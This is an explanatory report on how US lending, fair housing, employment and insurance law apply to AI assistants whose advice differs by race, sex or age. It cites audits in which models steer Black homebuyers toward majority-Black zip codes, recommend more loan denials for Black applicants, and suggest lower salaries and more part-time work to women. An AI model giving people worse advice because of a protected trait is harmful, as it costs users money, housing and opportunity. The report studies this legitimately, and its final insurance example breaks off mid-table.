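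Critics can point out that the same Supreme Court decision also allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans and similar transactions, which has no "otherwise" phrase and closely resembles ECOA. The CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel reply that the Court read that section in light of a neighboring provision about consequences, which ECOA lacks. That reading is plausible, but the Court explained so little that a judge could reasonably reject it.

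The history of the statute favors the critics. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and it cited Griggs as a guide. Regulators followed that view for almost 50 years under administrations of both parties. The Office of Legal Counsel itself informally advised the CFPB in 2018 that the view was reasonable. The Office now explains that courts then accepted any reasonable agency reading, but today look for the single best one. Because the current Supreme Court gives committee reports little weight, the argument from the text may well prevail.

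Appeals courts have given little guidance on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB counts two that have accepted it, both with limited analysis. The Office of Legal Counsel says none has squarely done so.

The opinion's account of intent may matter as much for AI assistants as its conclusion does. The office writes that ECOA applies only when a protected trait is "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". If a model lowers Lakisha's figure because of her name, nobody at the bank has consciously considered her race, so even a conclusive audit might not prove a violation. But the office also relies on but-for causation, which Lakisha's audit could establish.

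Many of the rule's opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for AI models because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit, and that Congress had made the choice in any case. The CFPB did not explain in either reply how a borrower could prove intent when a model's behavior surprised the bank that used it.

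### The suits against the rule

Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two fair lending compliance companies sued in Washington, D.C., according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). They argue that parts of the rule conflict with ECOA, that the CFPB didn't answer important objections, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, lacked the authority to issue it. They also argue that the 32-day comment period was too short. The CFPB says the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time.

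The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to block the rule during the case, and that both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29 in Massachusetts. It challenges the changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. As of early December 2026, no ruling or stay had been reported in either case.

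A court ruling against the current CFPB rule would probably help future borrowers more than those who use a chatbot now. ECOA protects lenders who follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A bank could therefore try to rely on the current rule to defend its conduct while the rule was in force.

### How models treat loan applicants

The clearest evidence of racial bias by language models in lending comes from a study of mortgage decisions, not of advice to borrowers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models from several leading companies on real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants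 would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate.

Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Under the effects test, a lender that refused to add such a simple instruction would have struggled to defend itself, because the instruction is an obvious less discriminatory alternative. Under the new rule, the refusal matters only as possible evidence of intent.

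Newer models may behave differently, since Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 audit found no significant racial gap in loan applications, although it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

Both studies concern third-person fairness, so they don't show what an assistant would tell a user named Lakisha. An audit of loan advice would need to record the suggested amount, the number and cost of the products, and whether the assistant mentions the cheapest loan the user qualifies for. It should also record whether the assistant invites the user to apply.

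If a bank runs such an audit itself, ECOA generally prevents regulators and applicants from obtaining the results, as long as the audit qualifies as a self-test and the bank corrects any likely violations it finds. Regulation B counts tests with fictitious applicants as self-tests, and sending invented customers to a chatbot is much the same. But the April 2026 rule deleted a reference to prospective applicants from the list of people who can't obtain the results. The CFPB said it intended no substantive change, while state attorneys general warned that lenders would test less if prospective applicants could use the results against them. That risk is particularly high for chatbot audits, because many of the conversations they imitate take place before anyone applies.

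## When does a housing recommendation become racial steering?

A housing recommendation becomes racial steering when an adviser directs people who want equivalent properties "to different areas according to their race," as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in Gladstone Realtors v. Village of Bellwood (1979). The adviser doesn't have to refuse anyone a home or lie about what is for sale. Because the advice itself is the violation, steering is the closest legal model for tailored answers from an AI assistant.

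### What an adviser may not do

The Fair Housing Act doesn't mention steering, but courts treat it as a violation of the act's rules against making a home unavailable because of race and against racial discrimination in services connected with a sale. HUD's regulations, *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (eCFR, 1989), more specifically forbid restricting a person's housing choices "by word or conduct" because of race in ways that tend to perpetuate segregation or discourage choices in a neighborhood. An adviser breaks the rule if, because of race, she tells a buyer that he wouldn't be comfortable with a neighborhood's residents or doesn't mention its attractions.

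Omissions therefore count as steering, for example when a housing adviser doesn't mention a neighborhood's good schools because the buyer is Black. The new credit rule on discouragement doesn't cover omissions.

An adviser may still give buyers different lists if their budgets, commutes or requests differ. In April, after several listing sites had removed crime data, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, Craig Trainor (2026), wrote to the industry that advisers may also discuss crime and schools. He said that an agent who directs every client toward low-crime areas with good schools is treating the races equally, but that treating clients differently because of their race is unlawful.

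### Paired testing

Buyers normally see only the recommendations made to them, so fair housing groups use paired testing to look for steering. They train two testers, one Black and one white, to present the same finances, family size and preferences to the same agent, then compare the areas the agent suggests.

In 1985 officials in Bellwood, a Chicago suburb, commissioned tests of several real estate agencies. Twenty-eight couples, some Black and some white, posed as buyers at one of them, Raj Realty. The firm mostly showed Black couples homes in integrated Bellwood and white couples homes in the white suburbs around it. A jury found the firm liable, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors they didn't need to find intent. In *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), Judge Posner held that a broker who treats customers differently because of their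 race breaks the law. A jury may infer such treatment from a racial pattern in the homes a broker shows, if he has no legitimate explanation for it.

The court threw out the claim against one agent. He had repeatedly taken the listings book from a Black couple and turned it back to the Bellwood pages, but no white couple had dealt with him, so there was no evidence that he treated white buyers differently. Similarly, a screenshot of one chatbot answer wouldn't show whether the chatbot answers users of other races differently.

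Posner also held that testers can sue over unequal treatment even though they don't want a home, extending the Supreme Court's decision in Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982). No court appears to have decided whether that rule covers a person who sends scripted prompts to an assistant. Fair housing groups have had a harder time suing in their own name since FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an organization can't create an injury just by spending money to oppose the defendant.

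### From GPT-4 to seven models

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) conducted the first audit of racial steering by GPT-4. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 consistently directed Black and white users to neighborhoods where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. It often directed people with federal rent vouchers to areas with fewer opportunities. When users didn't mention their race, the recommendations were most similar to those for white users.

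Samad and colleagues, who are affiliated with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), extended the test to seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. They told each model to act as a real estate agent and recommend five zip codes to a homebuyer moving to Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. There were three versions:

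- **Race only:** the prompt gave no other information about the buyer.
- **Preference:** the prompt added one of four sets of wishes, such as a quiet area with good schools or a short commute within a fixed budget.
- **Inferred priorities:** the prompt also asked the model to infer the buyer's likely priorities first and use them to choose.

The researchers repeated each combination 20 times, for 2,880 data points per model and 20,160 in total. They then calculated how often each model recommended each zip code and compared this with the share of residents there who belonged to the buyer's group. The invented figures below show the calculation for Black buyers.

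| Zip code | Black share of residents | Share of recommendations | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| B | 60% | 35% | 1 |
| C | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 12% | 0 |
| E | 5% | 8% | 0 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Here n is the number of zip codes. A value of 1 means that the model recommended zip codes in exact order of their Black population, and −1 means the reverse order. A high value doesn't prove steering, because the model might give everyone the same list and so treat the races equally. A court would need to compare the lists given to users of different races.

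Samad and colleagues report 63 statistically significant correlations out of a possible 252, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. In 50 of the 63, the model favored areas with more residents of the buyer's own group. In the other 13, it favored areas with fewer. The table shows the significant results for Black buyers in all four cities, and for the other two groups in Houston.

| Buyer and city | Race only | Preference | Inferred priorities |
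|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Chicago | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| Black, Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 | Gemini 0.59, Claude 0.36 |
| Black, New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.39, Claude 0.38 | Claude 0.45 |
| Black, Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | None |
| Hispanic, Houston | Llama −0.48 | Llama −0.64, DeepSeek −0.47, Grok −0.39 | GPT-4o −0.31, Llama −0.39, Grok −0.41 |
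| White, Houston | GPT-4o 0.56 | Mistral 0.61, Claude 0.60, Llama 0.58, Grok 0.54 | Claude 0.68, Llama 0.58, GPT-4o 0.37 |

The individual figures are less certain than they look. Mistral's 0.90 in Los Angeles has a p-value of 0.002, consistent with a calculation covering only about eight zip codes. A few different answers could have changed the 0.90 considerably.

Samad and colleagues conclude that models steer more when told what the buyer wants, because they interpret the same preference differently depending on the buyer's race. The number of significant correlations rose from 18 with race alone to 25 with a preference added. But the test with preferences had four times as many replies, which makes a correlation easier to detect, and in Los Angeles the number of significant correlations fell from seven to four.

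### A family in Chicago, and the reversal in Houston

The example that looks most like steering in the legal sense is in the Chicago results. The buyers in the prompt had two small children, valued safety and community, and wanted a four-bedroom house in a quiet area with good schools and nearby parks. When the family was Black, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side. When the family was Hispanic or white, or the prompt didn't mention race, the models mainly recommended the North Side.

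The South Side zip codes often scored poorly on an opportunity index that combines seven census measures, including income, unemployment and poverty. The index also counts high rents as a sign of opportunity, so a low score doesn't always mean a worse place to live. But the families had asked for the same things, and only the Black family's list was different. A human agent who did this would have trouble justifying it even under Trainor's narrow definition of steering.

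Steering was less common when buyers asked for a single-level house within their budget and no more than 30 minutes from downtown, and outside Houston these requests tended not to produce steering. One possible reason is that a commute time leaves the model less room for interpretation than the word "community" does.

In Houston, adding preferences reversed the pattern for Black buyers, and models directed Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas in all three versions. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link the models learned between race and neighborhood, but they did not test this. An audit of Chicago alone would have missed the reversal, so a company that operates nationally needs to test city by city.

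Asking the model to infer the buyer's priorities first had mixed effects. It often weakened the correlations for Black buyers and eliminated the significant ones for Hispanic buyers in Chicago, but for white buyers the correlations rose in some cities and fell in others. In Houston, no model significantly favored Black areas for Black buyers or Hispanic areas for Hispanic buyers, but some significantly favored white areas for both groups. The instruction may have removed the unequal treatment if white buyers received the same list. If they didn't, the models may have replaced one kind of steering with another, since directing Black buyers away from Black neighborhoods because of their race is also unlawful.

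The study's models are old by December 2026 standards, and its prompts stated the buyer's race outright. The results might differ if a model picked up the buyer's race from a name or a stored memory. The researchers also disabled internet access, so the models couldn't look up current listings.

There is little published evidence on newer systems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Liu and colleagues' task for other models. Its prompt is closer to an ordinary chat because the user states their own race. The model chooses from a fixed list of 20 neighborhoods, which makes it easier to compare what Black and white users receive. No published audit appears to have tested a listing service inside a chatbot, although ChatGPT users can now search Zillow from a conversation. Such an audit would need to record both the areas the assistant searches and the homes it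 shows, because steering could happen at either stage.

### If the user mentioned race

When users tell an assistant their race, the provider could argue that they wanted it considered. Posner's opinion partly supports this argument. In his example, a Black buyer asks to live in an integrated community, and the agent shows him homes only in Bellwood. Posner reasoned that the agent isn't steering because he is giving the buyer what he asked for, provided he would have helped him equally if he had wanted a white community.

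A user can mention their race without asking the assistant to consider it. A user who writes "We're a Black family moving to Chicago and need good schools" has asked about schools. If the assistant responds with South Side zip codes that it wouldn't suggest to a white family, it has guessed a preference from the user's race. If the user asks for a neighborhood with many Black families, the assistant can answer, and a white user who makes the same request should get the same list. When the assistant can't tell whether race matters to the user, it can ask.

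Other people's preferences are not a defense to steering. Posner noted that a broker who follows a seller's instruction not to show a house to Black buyers breaks the law. A provider therefore couldn't justify the Chicago lists on the grounds that many Black families already live on the South Side.

### Who is answerable for the recommendation

The law applies most clearly to a real estate agent who asks an assistant for suggestions and passes them on to a client. Samad and colleagues' prompts resemble this situation, since they describe a buyer to a model acting as a real estate agent. If a human agent types in her client's race and forwards the list, she has chosen to make race part of the search. She had no good reason to include it, even if she says she didn't expect it to change the answer. Her firm is liable for her discrimination even if it didn't know about it.

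The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main trade association, tells agents in *FAQs on Steering, Crime and Schools* that they still may not direct buyers by race. Its ethics code lets members share neighborhood demographics that aren't racial, ethnic or religious, according to NAR's *HUD Issues Dear Colleague Letter on School and Crime Data*. An agent who has an AI assistant tell a client which areas are mostly Black may therefore break the code, even where Posner would see no steering.

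A listing company that runs its own assistant is probably covered if it also works as a broker, as Redfin does. HUD defines a broker or agent as anyone authorized to act for another person in any matter related to a sale or rental. A site that only displays listings could argue that it doesn't act for anyone. But federal regulations also make a company liable if it should have known about a third party's housing discrimination, had the power to correct it and failed to act promptly. A listing company that licensed its model from a developer could at least change the model's instructions or withhold the user's race from it. The user would still have to show that the model's answer was discriminatory.

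It is less clear whether the act covers a general-purpose assistant. HUD's steering rule isn't limited to brokers. It covers words or conduct connected with "seeking" a home, and a user who asks ChatGPT where to live is doing that. OpenAI could argue that suggesting five zip codes doesn't make homes elsewhere unavailable, and that courts don't have to defer to HUD's reading of the statute. Posner read the statute more broadly, writing that any effort by an agent to discourage a buyer violates it, even without an outright refusal.

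The Justice Department has already used the act against a technology company that neither sells nor rents homes. Its 2022 suit accused Meta of disparate treatment and disparate impact in how it delivered housing ads. In a settlement that June, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce the demographic gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. The settlement didn't set a precedent, and a chatbot's answer usually isn't a housing advertisement, which the act expressly covers. But the remedy could work for an assistant too, because a provider could measure how its recommendations differ by race and adjust the system without banning housing advice.

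### Steering claims without disparate impact

HUD is trying to remove disparate impact from its housing regulations. In January HUD (2026) proposed deleting its test for disparate impact and a sentence that lets plaintiffs use effects to prove the examples of discrimination listed in the regulations. That sentence was still in force in July. In August HUD proposed similar changes to its rules for recipients of federal funds, and the comment period closed on October 9, according to HUD's notice. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

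HUD says the proposal leaves the question of disparate impact to the courts, where Inclusive Communities still allows these claims. NFHA (2026) disputes this in its comment on the rule, because HUD had already announced that it wouldn't enforce disparate impact claims and was pressing the groups it funds to stop fully enforcing the Fair Housing Act.

The proposal doesn't change the steering rule, and a steering claim may not need disparate impact. If an assistant recommends different zip codes to a family because the family is Black, that is disparate treatment. Posner wrote that he couldn't imagine a practice at Raj Realty that would support a disparate impact claim. He thought it unreasonable to hold one broker responsible for the combined effect of many brokers serving their customers' wishes. That reasoning is less persuasive for an assistant, because one provider may advise more buyers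 than all of a suburb's brokers and can change every answer at once.

Intent is still the main difficulty when nobody at the company chose the pattern. Trainor quotes a Supreme Court justice's view that acting "because of" a trait involves an intentional choice in which the trait plays some role in the actor's thinking. Posner called intent "a chameleon, a puzzle, and possibly a chimera" and suggested a judge could avoid the word by asking the jury whether the defendant treated people differently because of their race. A buyer with a good audit would have a strong case under that instruction but a much weaker one under Trainor's reading.

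The act can be enforced without HUD. NCREC's *Fair Housing*, a bulletin from North Carolina's real estate regulator, reminds brokers that federal and state fair housing laws still apply even though HUD has withdrawn some of its guidance, and that private parties can sue to enforce some of those laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, according to NFHA. A private plaintiff generally has two years to sue under the federal act, but should save the conversation and have someone run the comparison before the provider retires the model.

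## How does employment law treat pay, career and hiring advice?

Employment law generally forbids employers and recruiters from using an AI assistant that gives people worse advice because of their race, sex or another protected trait. It mostly doesn't apply to a general-purpose assistant, even if a woman loses money by following its advice. Title VII regulates particular kinds of organization, mainly employers and employment agencies, whereas HUD's steering rule isn't limited to brokers.

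### Who is an employer or an employment agency?

Title VII defines an employer as a business with at least 15 employees, or "any agent" of one. An employer may not discriminate in hiring, pay or other terms of employment. It also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants by a protected trait in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities.

If a chatbot on a hospital's careers page suggests nursing posts to women and management posts to men with the same experience, the hospital is arguably classifying applicants by sex, even if it never formally rejects anyone. Salary advice can also be discriminatory. Suppose the chatbot tells Anna to enter $118,000 as her expected pay, but would have told a man with the same experience to enter $124,000. If the hospital then offers her $118,000, her sex has affected her pay. If it offers $124,000 anyway, she has a weaker claim, because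 Muldrow requires some harm to a term or condition of employment. The same rules apply to an internal assistant that advises staff on promotions or leave.

An employment agency is anyone who regularly undertakes, "with or without compensation", to procure workers for employers or job opportunities for workers. An agency may not refuse to refer people because of a protected trait, and it may not "classify or refer" them on that basis. An agency that sends women to receptionist jobs and men to sales jobs breaks the law even though everyone gets a referral. A narrow exception covers jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin.

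A job-matching service probably counts as an employment agency if it picks vacancies for its users and puts those users forward to employers. A site that only displays job ads is more like a newspaper, and a federal court held in Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Co. (1970) that printing such ads doesn't make a newspaper an employment agency.

A general-purpose assistant that answers a question about salary isn't finding anyone a job. The argument for treating an assistant as an employment agency is stronger if it searches for vacancies and submits applications for many users, and offering the service for free wouldn't be a defense. But no court appears to have applied the legal definition of an employment agency to such an assistant.

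| Who runs the assistant | What it does | Does Title VII apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer | Advises applicants or staff on jobs and pay | Yes, if the employer has at least 15 employees |
| A job-matching service | Picks vacancies and puts users forward to employers | Probably, as an employment agency |
| A software vendor | Screens or ranks applicants for employers | Possibly, as the employers' agent |
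| A general-purpose provider | Advises a job seeker who asks | Probably not |

### Mobley v. Workday

The idea that a software vendor can be an employer's agent comes mainly from one case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Workday wasn't the one hiring, so Mobley needed a legal theory that would make it liable.

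He first argued that Workday was an employment agency. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let him revise it. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), he hadn't explained whether the software screened applicants by the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

Mobley's new complaint added the theories that Workday was the employers' agent and that it was an "indirect employer" because it controlled access to jobs at other companies. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024 Judge Lin again rejected the employment agency theory because, according to Mondaq, Mobley hadn't shown that Workday "procured" employees by recruiting or soliciting candidates. But she accepted the agent theory because employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. Using a spreadsheet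 to sort applications by a rule the employer wrote would not count as this kind of delegation.

The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She accepted that using algorithmic screening tools was a specific employment practice. Mobley had no statistics on other applicants, but she found it plausible that something other than his qualifications was responsible for his rejections, given their number and speed and his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data.

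In May 2025 the judge preliminarily let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which each person must choose to join. That July she included applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday had argued that HiredScore used different algorithms, but she left that issue for later. The case could affect a very large number of people, since court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

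On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law could protect applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. At a hearing, she had called the company's contrary argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Many AI companies are based in California, so the ruling could help applicants in other states if those companies screen candidates for employers. Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software used gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

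On November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chose whether to turn on the disputed features and that, for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that the software ever scored them.

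Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates with the feature on and off. Workday's point about the missing evidence on age is stronger. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, and Workday says their expert neither analyzed age nor gave an opinion on causation.

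The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, Mobley could still pursue his own claims, but few other applicants could afford to pursue theirs. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

The agent theory would fit a chatbot that interviews applicants and decides who advances. It would fit less easily if the chatbot only answers their questions about pay, unless the employer uses it to negotiate. Workers don't need the theory when an employer runs its own AI system. Banks and colleagues cite both Mobley and Does 1 Through 26 v. Meta, filed in July 2026, as workplace discrimination suits over employers' use of AI.

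### How much does career advice differ?

In 2025 *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested salary advice with a prompt that many users could have written. The user stated an identity, such as "I am a female", named a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver, and asked what base salary to request as an opening offer. The researchers varied sex, ethnicity and whether the user was an expatriate, migrant or refugee, and asked each question 30 times.

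| Model | Significant differences, out of 100 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21 |

Chance alone would produce about five significant differences per model. Some of the suggested salaries were substantially lower for women than for men, though the study shows the dollar amounts only in charts. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The suggested salary was significantly higher for the "male Asian expatriate" than for the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The comparison is extreme by design, and "refugee" may suggest differences in local work experience as well as origin. But an assistant with memory could gradually collect several such traits about a real user.

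Born and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models. All four models in their main experiment recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap was about ten times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) as for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594), so the average of $5,820 describes none of them well. In an earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended questions, in which the user stated their gender, the gap was $2,408.

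The models also gave men and women different advice about what else to negotiate. Born and colleagues asked the models to rank 25 employment terms, then calculated an odds ratio for each. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
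| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

The prompts did not mention children or a wish for flexibility. The rankings closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a traditional breadwinner and which suit a caregiver. In Manhart, the Supreme Court rejected using a true group average to decide how to treat an individual, which weakens any argument by a provider that the models were predicting what many women want. A staffing agency whose assistant directed women toward part-time work because many women want it would risk breaking the ban on classifying and referring people by sex.

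This difference may be harder to notice than the salary gap. Advice to ask for flexible hours seems reasonable on its own, and Anna wouldn't know that Daniel had been told to ask for stock options.

Audits in other countries also find large differences, but their headline figures need careful reading. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 39,150 prompts from fictional technology workers in India, who asked about starting salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. The prompts were in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and each stated one trait, such as the user's caste, religion, gender or disability. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2 percent on average, ranging from 8.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9 percent for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. GPT-5.4 averaged 19 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 12 percent.

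The researchers divided the gap between two answers by their average:

gap = |a − b| / [(a + b)/2] × 100

If a model tells one user to expect a 10 percent raise and another to expect 12 percent, the measured gap is 2/11, or about 18 percent, even though their new salaries would differ by less than 2 percent. The measure also ignores direction, so random variation adds to the average instead of canceling out. The researchers used the models' least random setting, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

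They therefore also checked whether the same groups kept getting higher figures, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). The highest average score was 0.344, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Hinglish. Every model was more consistent than chance, but the order still changed considerably from one question to another. It also differed between models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower figures to women and non-binary users, while Kimi K2.5 gave its lowest to men and its highest to non-binary users.

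Testing an employer's software can't substitute for testing the advice workers get. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) compared similar salary questions from an employee and an employer. GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on which of them asked, far more than most of the gender gaps in later audits.

On the employer's side, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested how five mostly older models estimated salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

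The names were only part of the cause, because the male versions also used words such as "technical" and "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "understanding" and "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still detectably raised the estimate in four of eight tests. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A legal claim would have to separate the two effects, since lowering an estimate because of a woman's name looks like disparate treatment, while lowering it for anyone who uses the word "empathetic" is closer to disparate impact.

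### A real loss outside Title VII

Suppose Anna asks a general-purpose assistant what salary to request, follows its advice and gets $118,000 from an employer that would have paid $124,000. She loses $6,000 in the first year and, if both salaries would have grown by 3 percent a year, about $69,000 over ten years.

Title VII probably gives Anna no claim against the provider. The provider didn't employ her or find her the job, and it wasn't the employer's agent, because it was advising her. She could try relying on Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson (1973), in which a federal appeals court held that Title VII can cover an organization that interferes with someone's access to jobs with others. The court let a male private nurse sue a hospital that had allegedly kept him from working for female patients. But the hospital controlled whether the nurse reached his patients, whereas the assistant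 couldn't stop Anna from asking for more.

Title VII may not help Anna against the employer either, because the employer paid what she asked for and may treat men the same way. She might have a stronger claim under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment and doesn't require proof of intent. If Daniel has the same job and earns $124,000, the employer must show that something other than sex explains the difference. It would probably say that he asked for more, and courts have disagreed about whether that is a sufficient defense. If Anna won, the employer would have to pay for a gap that the assistant's advice had helped to create.

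Her better options against the provider are the state public accommodation and consumer protection laws that cover services generally. She could also claim negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on in a business decision. She wouldn't have to prove discrimination, but a suggested opening figure is closer to an opinion than a false statement, and the provider would point to its warnings that the assistant can make mistakes.

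She would also need to prove that the advice changed her salary. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain. Even if only a small share of users follow an assistant's figure, the total effect could be large. Nair and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of nearly 3 million ChatGPT messages a day about pay in the United States alone.

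### What is different about age?

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) has similar rules for employers and employment agencies, but covers only employers with at least 20 employees. A general-purpose assistant that recommends lower salaries to older users, as Kearney and colleagues found two models did, is therefore probably outside this statute too.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 or over from worse treatment because they are older. A staffing agency would risk a claim if its assistant told a 58-year-old to ask for less pay than an equally qualified 42-year-old, even though both are in the protected group. If the assistant instead told the 42-year-old to ask for less, the 42-year-old would have no federal age-discrimination claim, because the Supreme Court held in General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline (2004) that the act doesn't forbid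 favoring older workers over younger ones.

Claims of intentional age discrimination are harder to win than intentional discrimination claims under Title VII. In Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009), the Supreme Court held that age must be a but-for cause of the decision, so a worker can't win by showing only that age was a motivating factor.

Older workers can bring disparate impact claims, but employers have an easier defense. They need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that the practice was a business necessity. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), a city had given larger percentage raises to junior police officers, who were mostly younger, to match pay in nearby cities. The Supreme Court accepted that older officers could sue over the plan's effect, but ruled for the city because its reason was reasonable. An employer could similarly defend an assistant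 that recommends larger raises for junior staff if their pay has fallen behind the market.

The law is less settled on whether job applicants can bring these claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that this part of the ADEA protects only existing employees, though neither ruling binds the California court hearing Mobley's case. Elsewhere, a 60-year-old screened out by an employer's chatbot may need to prove intent or rely on state law. Some states also protect younger adults. New York and New Jersey laws generally cover workers from age 18.

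## Why does insurance law allow some group-based differences?

Insurance law allows some group-based differences because insurers set prices by sorting people into groups with similar expected costs. A life insurer can't know when a particular woman will die, but it can estimate how many of 1,000 women her age will die this year. State insurance codes forbid "unfair discrimination", which generally means charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. If reliable data show that two groups differ in expected cost, an insurer may usually charge them different prices, unless a law bans the use of the trait that distinguishes them.

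This defense, called actuarial justification, was developed for prices. An insurer's assistant may also explain policies, suggest how much coverage to buy and choose which products to mention. Cost data can justify much less of the difference between groups in these answers than in prices.

### A premium for Anna and a premium for Daniel

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men of the same age each buy $100,000 of life insurance for one year. The insurer expects two of the women and three of the men to die. Ignoring overheads and profit, it needs $200 from each woman and $300 from each man.

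If an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and expects claims to average $300 per man and $200 per woman, it can cover those claims by charging everyone $250. Each woman then pays $50 more than her expected cost, which an actuary would call unfair to women. Some women may also cancel. If half of them do, the average cost per remaining customer rises to about $267, and raising the price to cover it gives more women a reason to leave. The risk of this process, called adverse selection, is the main practical argument for pricing by group.

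Anti-discrimination law asks instead how the price treats each individual. Suppose smoking explains the whole gap between the sexes:

| Group | Expected cost per person |
|---|---|
| Non-smokers of either sex | $150 |
| Smokers of either sex | $650 |
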